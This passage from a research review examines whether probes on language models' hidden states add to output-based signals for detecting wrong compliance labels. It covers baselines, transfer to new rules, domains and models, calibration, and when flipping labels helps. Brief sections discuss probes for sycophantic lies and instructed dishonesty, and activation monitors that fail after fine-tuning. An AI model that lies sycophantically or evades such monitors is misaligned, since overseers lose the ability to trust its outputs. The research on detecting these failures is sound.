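They combined the blocks by *stacking*. A logistic regression on each block gave every case an error score, and another logistic regression combined the five scores into one. They then repeated the last step with a sixth score, from a logistic regression on hidden states taken 70% of the way up the model. The combining regression learned from scores for cases that the earlier regressions had not seen, which kept an overfitted block from looking too reliable. The gain from hidden states is

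gain = AUROC(output signals + hidden states) − AUROC(output signals)

| Model and task | Output signals | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifier recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) |
| Llama, identifier recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) |
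| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 (0.0447 to 0.0751) |

All four gains are distinguishable from zero. Hidden states alone did best on identifier recall (0.94), where they added the least, so reporting only that score would give a misleading idea of their value.

The gains differ less in relative terms. Subtracting the AUROC from 1 gives the share of pairs, each with one wrong and one right answer, that a detector ranks in the wrong order. For Qwen, hidden states reduced this share from 1.11% to 0.95% on identifier recall and from 18.0% to 15.1% on multiple choice, cuts of about 14% and 16%. For Llama, the cuts were 14% and 24%. Much of the difference in gains between the tasks therefore arises because identifier recall has little room for improvement.

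### Why the identifier alone scores 0.98

The scoring rule makes errors in identifier recall unusually easy to detect. A response counts as wrong only if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist in the catalogue, so a real identifier for the wrong weakness counts as correct. A detector can therefore find errors by learning which identifiers are invented. Qwen's 693 wrong responses contained only 238 different invented identifiers, many of which would have appeared in both the training and the test cases. Looking up each identifier in the catalogue would find every error without a detector.

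Li and colleagues planned a test on identifiers absent from training but couldn't run it, because 99% of the responses fell into a single group when they linked those that shared a prompt or an identifier. In a related analysis, they split the identifiers into five sets and redefined the labels and hidden states for each set. The output signals then scored only 0.81 for Qwen, and hidden states added 0.0285, about the same as on multiple choice. This fits the explanation that memorised identifiers leave hidden states little to add, although the changed labels make the comparison inexact.

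### How the baseline changes the gain

The gains of about 0.004 and 0.039 in the paper's abstract come from modified versions of the experiment. For the first, 0.0043, the researchers rewrote each of Qwen's identifiers as a separate statement that the identifier exists, and took hidden states from those statements. The second is for Llama on multiple choice, where adding the model's full response to the output signals lowered the gain from 0.0596 to 0.0387. Llama usually explains its choice, with a median response of 886 characters. Including this text improved the output signals from 0.7465 to 0.7689 but barely changed the combination with hidden states, so about a third of the original gain was available in text that any user could read. For Qwen, which usually returns a single letter, the same change lowered the gain only from 0.0289 to 0.0277.

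Removing signals from the baseline has a much larger effect. Without token probabilities and agreement among samples, Qwen's remaining output signals scored 0.57 on multiple choice, and the gain from adding hidden states rose from 0.03 to 0.26. The gain rose only because the baseline was so much weaker, since the combined detector's score fell from 0.849 to 0.825.

Even the full baseline could be stronger. On Qwen's multiple-choice questions, the generation block alone scored slightly higher than all five blocks together. Hidden states added 0.023 when measured against that block. The text blocks also rely on counts of words and short strings of characters, which can't show whether an explanation makes sense. A language model trained to read the same text might find more errors and leave less for hidden states to add.

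The researchers used a fixed layer and mostly linear detectors, which may miss some of what hidden states contain. They tried several alternatives on Qwen, but none beat the original logistic regression on multiple choice. On that task, decision trees gave a gain of 0.023, and a small neural network gave 0.0045, which is not distinguishable from zero.

### Confident misconceptions and ordinary questions

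Hidden states have a much larger advantage when a model is confidently wrong. Cho and colleagues compared their probes with three output-based measures: the entropy of the next-token probabilities; *semantic entropy*, which measures how much the meaning varies among repeated answers; and *P(True)*, the probability the model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. On TruthfulQA, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.94 across four models, compared with 0.44 to 0.64 for the output-based measures.

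For Qwen2-7B, they also compared P(True) with two centroids on other question sets:

| Question set | P(True) | Two centroids |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.477 | 0.929 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.952 | 0.967 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 0.931 | 0.963 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.925 | 0.914 |

The advantage nearly disappears on the other three sets. Language models confidently repeat many of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, and asking a model whether it agrees with its own misconception doesn't help. The flight-booking judge had a similar problem, since it repeated its labels consistently and most of them were wrong. If the TruthfulQA result carried over to compliance checks, a probe would be most useful for a judge like that.

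Some of the gap may come from training, because the centroids were computed from labelled answers and P(True) used none. The output measures were also tested separately, whereas Li and colleagues combined them. The scores are also limited to answers that the researchers supplied to the model.

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found that supplying answers can inflate a detector's AUROC by as much as 0.43. This affected four of the six widely used datasets they examined, and after they controlled for it, most established detectors scored near chance. Two trained probes on hidden states still reached 0.91 on the HaluBench dataset, over 0.12 more than a method that compares repeated answers. But on RAGTruth, which tests whether a response agrees with the documents it is based on, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. The failure on RAGTruth matters more here than the success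 on HaluBench, because comparing a response with a document is closer to a compliance check than answering trivia questions is.

### Probes as measures of uncertainty

Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, tested hidden states on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. They trained linear models to predict each layer's activity from the previous layer, separately for right and wrong answers, and used the fit of these models to judge new answers. Their baseline was the probability the language model assigned to its chosen answer.

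The best version raised the AUROC by 0.003 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.005 for Ministral-8B (not statistically significant) and 0.027 for SmolLM3-3B. For Qwen3-8B, the AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.83, mostly because that model's own probability predicted its errors so poorly. The layer-by-layer method did barely better than a simpler probe on the raw hidden states. Except for Qwen3-8B, the gains over the model's own probability are about as small as the judge probes' lead on JudgeBench, which was at most 0.02.

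The gains were larger on TriviaQA, where models write their own answers to factual questions. For all four models, a probe beat the better of semantic entropy and P(True) by 0.04 to 0.11. However, only the probe learned from labelled answers, and the researchers didn't test whether it would improve on the other two measures combined.

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) avoided this difference in training by using no labelled answers. They started with words that express doubt or certainty and calculated which directions in the hidden states make a model more likely to produce them. They then measured how far a model's hidden state pointed towards doubt at the end of its reasoning, and multiplied the result by the average entropy of the next-token probabilities during the reasoning.

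They tested three recent reasoning models on four question sets. Wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning, and length alone had an average AUROC of 0.686, compared with 0.711 for the full method. The researchers therefore also compared only responses of similar length:

| Model | Entropy alone | Hidden-state score alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.661 | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.689 | 0.667 | 0.710 |
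| Magistral 1.1 | 0.626 | 0.676 | 0.683 |

Adding the hidden-state score to entropy improved the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.06, which is close to what Li and colleagues found on multiple-choice questions. This is good evidence that hidden states contain information that entropy and length don't. A baseline that also included agreement among samples might reduce the gain, as it did for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Could another reader find the same errors?

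If a model's latent representations predict its errors better than its token probabilities do, the extra information may not be private to the model, because another model might get it from the text. Ashuach and colleagues tested this by predicting whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of another model that had read the same question. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and an embedding model with 8 billion.

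On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states had no clear advantage. Other models' hidden states did as well for two of the three models on factual questions and for all three on mathematics. The embedding model was slightly worse on factual questions and equally good on mathematics. This supports using text embeddings as RepV does, though the embedding model here saw only a question, while RepV's sees a plan and a rationale.

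The researchers suspected that the models' shared difficulty with many questions was hiding a difference between a model's own hidden states and another model's as predictors of its failures. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on 75% to 80% of questions, so signs that one model will fail also help to predict the other's failures. On the remaining questions, where only one model was right, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematics. The researchers think factual answers depend on what each model has memorised, which isn't available to another model.

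This comparison somewhat favours the model's own hidden states. On these questions, the first model is always wrong when the other is right, so any sign of the other model's success misleads the probe. The same handicap applied to mathematics, where the model's own hidden states showed no advantage, so it can't fully explain their advantage on trivia. A compliance check usually includes the rule and the case in the prompt, so it probably depends less on memorised facts than trivia does. If so, another model's hidden states might work nearly as well.

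Kirin (2026) studied a task closer to compliance in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. A model with 2.6 billion parameters received a few facts and rules and had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown. A program computed the reference labels. Kirin fitted a probe to the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only responses that had not stated an answer by that point. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the generated tokens.

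Most of that lead disappeared against better baselines. On 1,164 further questions, token probabilities and simple features of the question predicted errors about as well as the hidden states did. Adding the hidden states to these baselines improved the score by about 0.05, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true gain could be zero. A language model that Kirin trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe. When the model answered a question several times, the probe added nothing measurable to the agreement among those answers.

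The probe still detected more than how difficult a question was. In 73 pairs where the model gave one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time. But the trained reader could do this too, so much of the evidence was in the visible text.

### An experiment for compliance labels

None of these studies measures what hidden states add to a strong baseline for compliance labels. RepV's setting would suit such an experiment if an open model replaced o1-mini. The model checker could label 3,000 plan–rule pairs in five minutes. If the labelling model were wrong on 10% of them, it would make about 300 errors. Li and colleagues measured the gain to within about 0.01 with a similar number, 318 errors by Qwen on multiple choice.

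Researchers could then train a series of verifiers on the same cases, adding one source of information at a time:

1. The rule and the model's label.
2. The label's probability, and agreement among repeated labels and under rewordings of the rule.
3. The error score of a language model trained to read the rule, plan and rationale.
4. A text embedding, and the hidden states of a different model that has read the same text.
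5. The labelling model's own hidden states.

All pairs that involve the same plan should be in the same set, either training or test. Besides the AUROC, the researchers should report how many errors a person would find by reviewing the 10% of labels with the highest error scores, since a small gain in AUROC may not change that number. They should also test the verifiers on plans that the model labelled both ways in repeated runs. One of the two labels must be wrong, and a verifier can't identify it from the difficulty of the plan or the rule.

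A clear gain at the last step would be evidence that the labelling model's hidden states contain information about its errors that its output lacks. If the gain came earlier, from the trained reader or the other model's hidden states, a company could get the same benefit with a closed labelling model.

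## Does the separation hold for new rules, tasks and domains?

Most of the results so far come from testing the verifier on the same kind of case it was trained on. A company would want to keep using a verifier after rewording or adding a rule, starting to check a different kind of document, or replacing the labelling model. These changes cause different problems.

| Change | Example | What it does to the verifier |
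|---|---|---|
| Reworded rule | "Yield to oncoming cars" becomes "Let oncoming cars pass" | The vectors move, but the right labels should stay the same |
| New rule | A speed limit near schools | The right label for the same plan can change, and the labelling model may make new kinds of mistakes |
| New subject area | Contracts instead of driving plans | The vectors, the kinds of error and the error rate can all change |
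| New labelling model or version | A company replaces o1-mini | Different cases get wrong labels, and the new hidden states may not fit the old probe |

The tests below cover changes that arise in ordinary use, not inputs that someone has chosen to mislead the verifier.

### Reworded rules and new rules

RepV still worked when the rules were paraphrased, and Cho and colleagues found a similar result for paraphrased answers. Their probe for Qwen2-7B had an AUROC of 0.93 on reworded answers to new questions. But this was an easy test, because the rewording only added an opening such as "To be precise" to the original answer.

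Probes trained on simple factual statements can fail on negated ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), such probes on layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on the original statements but had an AUROC near 0 on negated versions, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones. Probes on middle layers worked on both. A developer who tested only affirmative statements would have no reason to avoid the early layers. Policies often express the same duty both ways ("must not share", "must keep private"), so a test set needs both forms.

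A new rule changes which labels are right. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied a similar change in what counts as honest. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's hidden states for definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one of these five types worked well on the other four. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.

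The probes also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement broke the instructions and counted as a lie. A probe trained on these reversed cases scored 0.28 on ordinary statements. The reversed cases most resemble a new compliance rule, because the statements were of a familiar kind and only the standard for judging them had changed.

A single probe trained on all the kinds did well on each of them, so the hidden states contain a direction that fits them all. This doesn't show that the probe would work on a kind it wasn't trained on.

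Researchers disagree about how much such directions have in common. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for factual recall work on one another's questions but not in specialised fields, and that the weight vectors of probes for different tasks are nearly perpendicular. Ying and colleagues reply that the usual measure of angle is misleading, because hidden states vary along only a small share of their dimensions. They weight the comparison of two probes, *w_A* and *w_B*, by the covariance matrix Σ of the new cases:

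cos_Σ(*w_A*, *w_B*) = *w_A*ᵀ Σ *w_B* / √((*w_A*ᵀ Σ *w_A*)(*w_B*ᵀ Σ *w_B*))

For example, the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they appear to point in nearly opposite directions. If the new cases have a variance of 100 in the first component and 1 in the second, with no covariance, the weighted cosine is 91/109, or 0.83. The two probes then rank the cases similarly, because their weights differ only on the second component, which varies much less than the first.

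The weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. However, the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new cases, and calculating it requires a probe trained on labels from the new domain. A developer who has those labels can measure the old probe's AUROC directly.

### New subject areas

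Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on science questions, commonsense questions and fact checking. They then trained probes on several datasets together, leaving out the test dataset each time. The table gives averages over the three new datasets for five of their eight models.

| Model | TruthfulQA itself | New datasets, trained on TruthfulQA only | New datasets, joint training |
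|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Across all eight models, probes trained on TruthfulQA alone scored 0.39 to 0.66. Joint training raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models, which all have at least a billion parameters. It barely helped the three GPT-2 models, which are smaller and not instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't show whether size or instruction tuning matters.

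The averages leave out HaluEval, the dataset where transfer was worst. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.18 to 0.47 on it, while probes trained on HaluEval scored about 0.98. Unlike TruthfulQA cases, HaluEval cases include a passage as well as a question and an answer. Many compliance checks also include a document, so this failure is relevant to them.

Differences between subjects can also be larger than the difference between right and wrong answers. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2026) wrote simple questions about arithmetic, history and counting, and altered some of the answers, such as 607 instead of 600 for 20 × 30. They calculated statistics that require no training, including one that measures how widely a response's hidden states are spread. All the statistics were related to errors, but they differed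 more between subjects.

Suppose right answers score 10 and wrong answers score 12 in arithmetic, while in history right answers score 20 and wrong answers score 22. The AUROC is 1 within each subject. If all four groups are the same size, the AUROC for both subjects combined is only 0.75, because right history answers score higher than wrong arithmetic answers.

Yeats and colleagues correct for this by comparing each answer's score with the average score of altered versions. For the answer 12, the altered versions are 13, 9 and 15. The method needs no labels and raised the AUROC on mixed subjects by at least 0.34, but it requires extra runs of the model. The gain may not carry over to two-way compliance labels, which have only one alternative to compare against. The questions were also artificial. Trained probes may be less sensitive to the subject than these statistics.

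Some methods transfer better. *TriLens* (2026) uses the entropy of next-token probabilities computed from each layer's hidden state. Its average AUROC was 0.85 when it was trained on one of four question sets and tested on another, compared with 0.91 when it was tested on the set it was trained on. Two other probes averaged 0.74 and 0.68 on new sets. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU. Both results concern question answering, and neither involves a new rule.

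### Verdicts on code

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) reports the test closest to label checking. Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then judged whether each program was correct, answering "Yes" or "No". The reference labels came from running the programs against tests, and verifiers predicted whether the model's verdict was right.

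The researchers also tried to isolate the part of the hidden state that determines the verdict. They learned six directions in the hidden state. When they copied one program's values along these directions into another program's hidden state, the model gave the first program's verdict for the second. The "causal probe" in the table uses only the values along these six directions.

| Model | Verifier | Same programming language | New language | Practical tasks, trained on them | Practical tasks, trained on contest problems |
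|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Model's own confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.555 | 0.552 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.639 | 0.480 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Causal probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.579 | 0.485 |
| gpt-oss | Model's own confidence | 0.542 | 0.536 | 0.597 | 0.598 |
| gpt-oss | Ordinary probe | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.507 | 0.478 |
| gpt-oss | Causal probe | 0.713 | 0.646 | 0.600 | 0.599 |

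In a new programming language, the score of Qwen3-Coder's causal probe fell by 0.03 and that of its ordinary probe fell by 0.09. Random sets of six directions did much worse than the learned set, so the advantage came from the choice of directions rather than from using only six. The causal probe had no such advantage for gpt-oss. Moving from contest problems to practical tasks was harder, and both of Qwen3-Coder's probes scored below 0.5 and did worse than the model's own confidence.

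Much of the information that carried over was about which problems were difficult. When the researchers compared verdicts on programs for the same problem in a new language, all the trained verifiers for Qwen3-Coder scored about 0.62.

### A different mix of errors

A new area can also bring a different mix of errors. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) examined wrong solutions to hard mathematics problems by two Qwen3 models. They restarted the model from many points in each solution and counted how often it then reached the right answer. In some solutions, the model had almost no chance of success even from the start. In others, the near misses, it could still have succeeded from every point tested. In the rest, its chance of success disappeared at a particular step.

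The researchers trained a probe to predict whether the final answer was right. It was calibrated overall and had an AUROC of 0.81. But for the larger, 8-billion-parameter model, it gave 81% of the solutions with a fatal step at least a 50% chance of being right, compared with 47% of the near misses. On a set of problems with more fatal steps and fewer near misses, the probe would miss more errors.

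A probe trained differently on the same hidden states ranked these two kinds of failure in the opposite order, so the weakness may come from the training rather than from information missing in the hidden states. No single probe found the fatal step more accurately than a rule that guessed its position from the solution's length. These results cover only one model family and only mathematics, and the location of the fatal step is uncertain because there were few restarts.

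### New labelling models and versions

A verifier that uses only the labelling model's text is the most likely to keep working when that model changes. *Grounding Probes* (2026) passes responses through a separate "observer" model and uses the observer's hidden states. On RAGTruth, the benchmark that tests responses against documents, this method had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 for each of the six models that wrote the responses. Leaving one of the six out of training, along with the documents used for testing, changed the AUROC for that model by only 0.003 on average.

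This is strong evidence of transfer to a new model on a familiar task. It is hard to reconcile with *PARALLAX*, where none of 22 methods did significantly better than chance on the same benchmark. The choice of observer and how the probe was trained may explain the difference, but we can't tell from these two studies.

Probes trained on the labelling model's own hidden states are harder to reuse on another model, because the other model's vectors have different coordinates and often a different number of dimensions. In experiments by Cho and colleagues, a probe trained on GPT-2 scored 0.59 on GPT-2-Medium, compared with 0.68 for a probe trained on GPT-2-Medium itself. A probe trained on GPT-2-Medium did no better than chance on GPT-2. Transfer between GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B also failed.

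One solution is to describe each case by its similarity to a fixed set of reference cases instead of by its coordinates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) used this method to move a probe from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion. The transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.948 on MMLU, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the larger model. A probe moved from the larger model to the smaller one performed near chance, but even a probe trained on the smaller model scored only 0.682.

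Updating a model can also make its probes unreliable. Duan (2026) found in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that probes usually survive quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, but often fail after fine-tuning. Probes for private information degraded most, while probes for whether a model refuses a request were fairly stable. In work by Ying and colleagues, for example, probes for ordinary truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 after the models were trained for chat.

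### How a projection can hide an unfamiliar case

A verifier may also fail to detect that a case is unfamiliar. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the line *x* + *y* = 8 separated the right labels from the wrong ones, so a projection could keep only the sum *x* + *y*. The two groups would still be separate, with sums of 3, 3 and 6 for the right labels and 11, 11 and 14 for the wrong ones.

A new case is at (−17, 20). Its coordinates sum to 3, as do those of the past case at (1, 2), where the label was right. The projection therefore maps both cases to the same point, although they are 25.5 apart in the original space. A verifier that measures distance only after the projection would rate the new case as familiar and reliable. It would still catch the remote case at (−10, −8), whose sum is −18, because the projection keeps the direction in which that case is remote.

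A linear projection *P* removes any difference *n* for which *Pn* = 0, since *P*(*h* + *n*) = *Ph*. A network that compresses 1,536 components to 10, as RepV's does, must also map some very different inputs to nearby points. The training loss doesn't penalize this, because it depends only on how well the network separates the training cases. RepV's plans for new robots fell into the same two groups as its driving plans, but the projected points can't show how similar the two sets of plans were before projection. Similarity-Distance-Magnitude verification has the same weakness in principle, because it measures distance after its adaptor has compressed the hidden states.

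Projecting representations onto fewer dimensions can also help a probe transfer to new subjects by removing details specific to the training data. Cho and colleagues found that, for Qwen2-7B, a probe on five dimensions transferred better than one on all 3,584. Using five dimensions raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.64 on science questions, from 0.47 to 0.61 on commonsense questions and from 0.69 to 0.79 on fact checking.

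A developer can use the projection to estimate whether the label is right and the original vector to check whether the case is familiar. In the example, the discarded quantity, *x* − *y*, lies between −1 and 1 for every past case but is −37 for the new one. With thousands of dimensions, the discarded part also varies for harmless reasons, such as document length, so a strict limit on it would reject many cases that the verifier could handle.

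### The same score at a different error rate

A verifier's probabilities can become wrong even if its evidence remains equally good. Suppose a certain score appears for 50% of wrong labels and 5% of right ones, so it is ten times as likely when a label is wrong.

| Among 1,000 labels | 20% are wrong | 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels with this score | 100 of 200 | 10 of 20 |
| Right labels with this score | 40 of 800 | 49 of 980 |
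| Chance that a label with this score is wrong | 71% | 17% |

This follows from Bayes' rule, under which seeing the score multiplies the odds of error by 10. At a 20% error rate, the odds rise from 0.25 to 2.5, a 71% probability of error. At a 2% error rate, they rise from about 0.02 to 0.2, a 17% probability. The AUROC is the same in both cases, so a test of ranking alone can't reveal the problem.

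Changes in the error rate can be large. The rates that Campos and colleagues report imply that Qwen3-Coder's verdicts were wrong on about 25% of contest programs and 46% of practical ones. If a given score were equally strong evidence of error on both, a score that meant a 50% chance of error on the contest programs would mean 72% on the practical ones. In fact, the scores were also weaker evidence on the practical programs. The judge probes' underconfidence on RewardBench was a milder example of a changed error rate.

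Trained detectors can reproduce the error rate of their training data. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), which tests whether detectors find the unsupported parts of a response, found that a detector trained on RAGTruth predicted too few errors on other summaries. A detector trained on a question-answering dataset predicted too many errors on question sets where errors were rarer.

### What the remedies need

Joint training needs labelled cases from several rules or subjects, and it works best when the new rule or subject resembles them. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), training on two question sets was not enough for robust transfer to a third. In *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026), a detector trained on three of four datasets and tested on the fourth had an F1 score of 78 when the fourth was TriviaQA, but only 59 when it was MMLU.

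Even training on many datasets may not make a probe reliable on a new one. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained probes for detecting intent on 28 datasets and tested them on a 29th, leaving out each dataset in turn. The best probe had an average AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.998 when training and test cases came from the same datasets. But accuracy at a fixed threshold had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 across the new datasets, so a company that adds one rule can't rely on getting the average result.

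To reject cases far from the original vectors, a developer needs those vectors, a distance limit and people to handle the rejected cases. This distance check can catch a contract sent to a verifier for driving plans. It may miss a new rule applied to a familiar plan, because the vector may hardly change, and it can't detect a change in the error rate among familiar-looking cases.

Recalibration requires labels from the new setting. If only the error rate has changed, the developer can multiply the verifier's odds by the new odds of error and divide by the old odds. But the new rate is hard to estimate when errors are rare. With 6 errors in 300 labels, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 0.7% to 4.3%, so the 17% in the example could be from about 7% to 31%.

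If the score no longer separates right labels from wrong ones, the developer has to refit the verifier. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports that simple linear probes adapt quickly to a new domain. Results from Cho and colleagues give a rough idea of how many labelled answers refitting takes. On TruthfulQA, centroids for Qwen2-7B had an AUROC of 0.78 with 25 labelled answers, 0.87 with 100 and 0.91 with 400. Half of those answers were wrong. To find the 50 errors for a set of 100, a developer would have to review about 500 labels if 10% of them were wrong, and about 2,500 if 2% were.

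Monitoring requires regularly collecting reference labels for randomly chosen cases, including those the verifier accepted. Suppose 1% of accepted labels are normally wrong, someone checks 100 accepted labels each month, and four or more errors trigger an alarm. The alarm would go off by chance in about 2% of normal months. If the error rate rose to 5%, the alarm would go off in about 74% of months. Duan recommends retesting probes after every fine-tuning, starting with those most likely to fail, and realigning them with the new hidden states. The realignment requires no new labels.

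## When does changing a label beat keeping it or abstaining?

A verifier can rank labels well and still make them worse by changing them. Suppose the labelling model is right on a share *a* of cases, and the verifier flags a share *s* of the wrong labels and a share *f* of the right ones. If the system flips every flagged label, the right labels afterwards are the right ones that the verifier left alone and the wrong ones that it flagged:

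accuracy after flipping = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*s*

This is higher than *a* only if (1 − *a*)*s* is greater than *af*, which gives the condition

*s*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The table applies one verifier, with *s* = 0.70 and *f* = 0.10, to two labelling models.

| Of 1,000 labels | Model right on 80% | Model right on 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels that flipping corrects | 140 of 200 | 35 of 50 |
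| Right labels that flipping spoils | 80 of 800 | 95 of 950 |
| Right labels afterwards | 860 | 890 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 86% in the first case and falls from 95% to 89% in the second. The verifier is equally good in both, but the stronger model makes fewer errors that the verifier can correct and produces more correct labels that it can spoil. A better labelling model therefore needs a better verifier. For label changes to raise accuracy, *s*/*f* must exceed 4 when the model is 80% accurate, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%.

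*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same condition for any step that revises a model's answers. Reitich notes that when the model is 95% accurate, a step that makes more than 1 in 19 right answers wrong can't improve accuracy, even if it corrects every wrong answer.

The condition holds exactly when more than half of the flagged labels are wrong, so developers can test it by checking a random sample of them, without estimating *a*, *s* or *f*. In the table, 64% of the flagged labels are wrong in the first case and 27% in the second. If 20 out of 30 sampled labels are wrong, that is fairly good evidence for flipping, since a result at least that high would occur about 5% of the time if half of all flagged labels were wrong. If too few are wrong, a stricter threshold may help, because the labels with the highest error scores are usually wrong more often.

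### Correction rates in practice

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports results for two methods of having Claude 3.5 Sonnet revise its own answers on three difficult question sets. The first corrected 40.8% of wrong answers and changed 7.5% of right ones to wrong, so it would break even at an initial accuracy of 84%. The second corrected 47.1% and changed 4.5% to wrong, so it would break even at 91%. If these rates stayed the same, both methods would lower the accuracy of a model that was right 95% of the time.

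The rates may well get worse as models improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one, and suggests that strong models make "deeper" errors. Three models are too few to establish that, but if it also holds for verifiers, *s* falls while the required ratio rises as models improve.

Repeating the correction doesn't remove the limit. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models repeated revision with the same two rates. If these rates stay constant, accuracy moves towards the break-even point, *s*/(*s* + *f*), so it approaches 100% only if revision never makes a right answer wrong. With *s* = 0.70 and *f* = 0.10, it moves towards 87.5%, whether the model starts at 80% or 95%.

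The change in accuracy after a correction can also understate how much the correction changed. In one of Reitich's experiments, the model Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems again after reading another model's solutions. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%, a net loss of 82 right answers, because Llama corrected 32 wrong answers but spoiled 114 right ones. With binary labels, the number of flips and the change in accuracy together give both counts, because every flip either corrects or spoils a label. If a verifier flips 20 of 200 labels and the number of right labels rises by 10, the verifier corrected 15 and spoiled 5.

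### A flipping verifier is a second classifier

Once the first label is known, predicting whether it is wrong is the same problem as predicting the right label. If the labelling model says "complies", then

P(label is wrong | case, "complies") = P(case violates the rule | case, "complies")

A verifier that flips the label when this probability exceeds 50% chooses the more probable of the two labels. It is a compliance classifier that takes the first classifier's label as an input. RepV's decision rule, which keeps the label in one cluster and reverses it in the other, is an example.

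The first label can be useful evidence for deciding whether to change it. Suppose compliant plans and violations are equally common, and the representation alone gives an 80% chance of a violation, or odds of 4 to 1. The labelling model has labelled the plan "complies". If the model is right 95% of the time on both kinds of plan, and its errors are unrelated to the evidence in the representation, its label multiplies the odds of a violation by 0.05/0.95. The odds fall to 4/19, a 17% chance of a violation, so the verifier should keep the label. If the model is right only 70% of the time, the odds are 4 × 0.30/0.70, a 63% chance, so the verifier should change it.

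Predicting the right label and predicting the labelling model's errors have the same ideal solution, but one can be easier to learn than the other. Suppose a plan violates the rule when some number is above 0, but the model labels it "violates" only when the number is above 1. A cutoff at 0 predicts the right label perfectly, but no single cutoff can isolate the errors, which lie between 0 and 1. Predicting errors is easier if the model is wrong exactly when its rationale contains a hedge. The hedge alone then identifies the errors, while a classifier that predicts compliance has to combine the hedge with the model's label. Developers should train both kinds of classifier on the same cases and inputs and compare them on held-out data. If the one that predicts compliance directly is more accurate, they can use its labels and drop the correction step.

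### Three or more labels

With more than two labels, knowing that a label is wrong no longer identifies the right one, so changing a label whenever it is probably wrong can mean choosing a less likely one. Suppose a compliance check gives "complies" a probability of 40%, and "violates" and "the rule doesn't apply" 30% each. "Complies" has a 60% chance of being wrong, but changing it to either of the others lowers the chance of being right from 40% to 30%.

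The correction also needs a method for choosing the replacement. If that method finds the right label for a share *g* of the wrong labels flagged, the condition becomes

*sg*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

With four labels and a random choice among the other three, *g* is one third, so *s*/*f* has to be three times as high as in the binary case. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the ratio has to exceed 12 instead of 4. A verifier trained only to separate right from wrong labels doesn't improve *g*. In Choi and Weber's emotion study, for example, a rule that called every label wrong was usually right, but it couldn't supply any correct emotions.

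### Passing doubtful cases to a person

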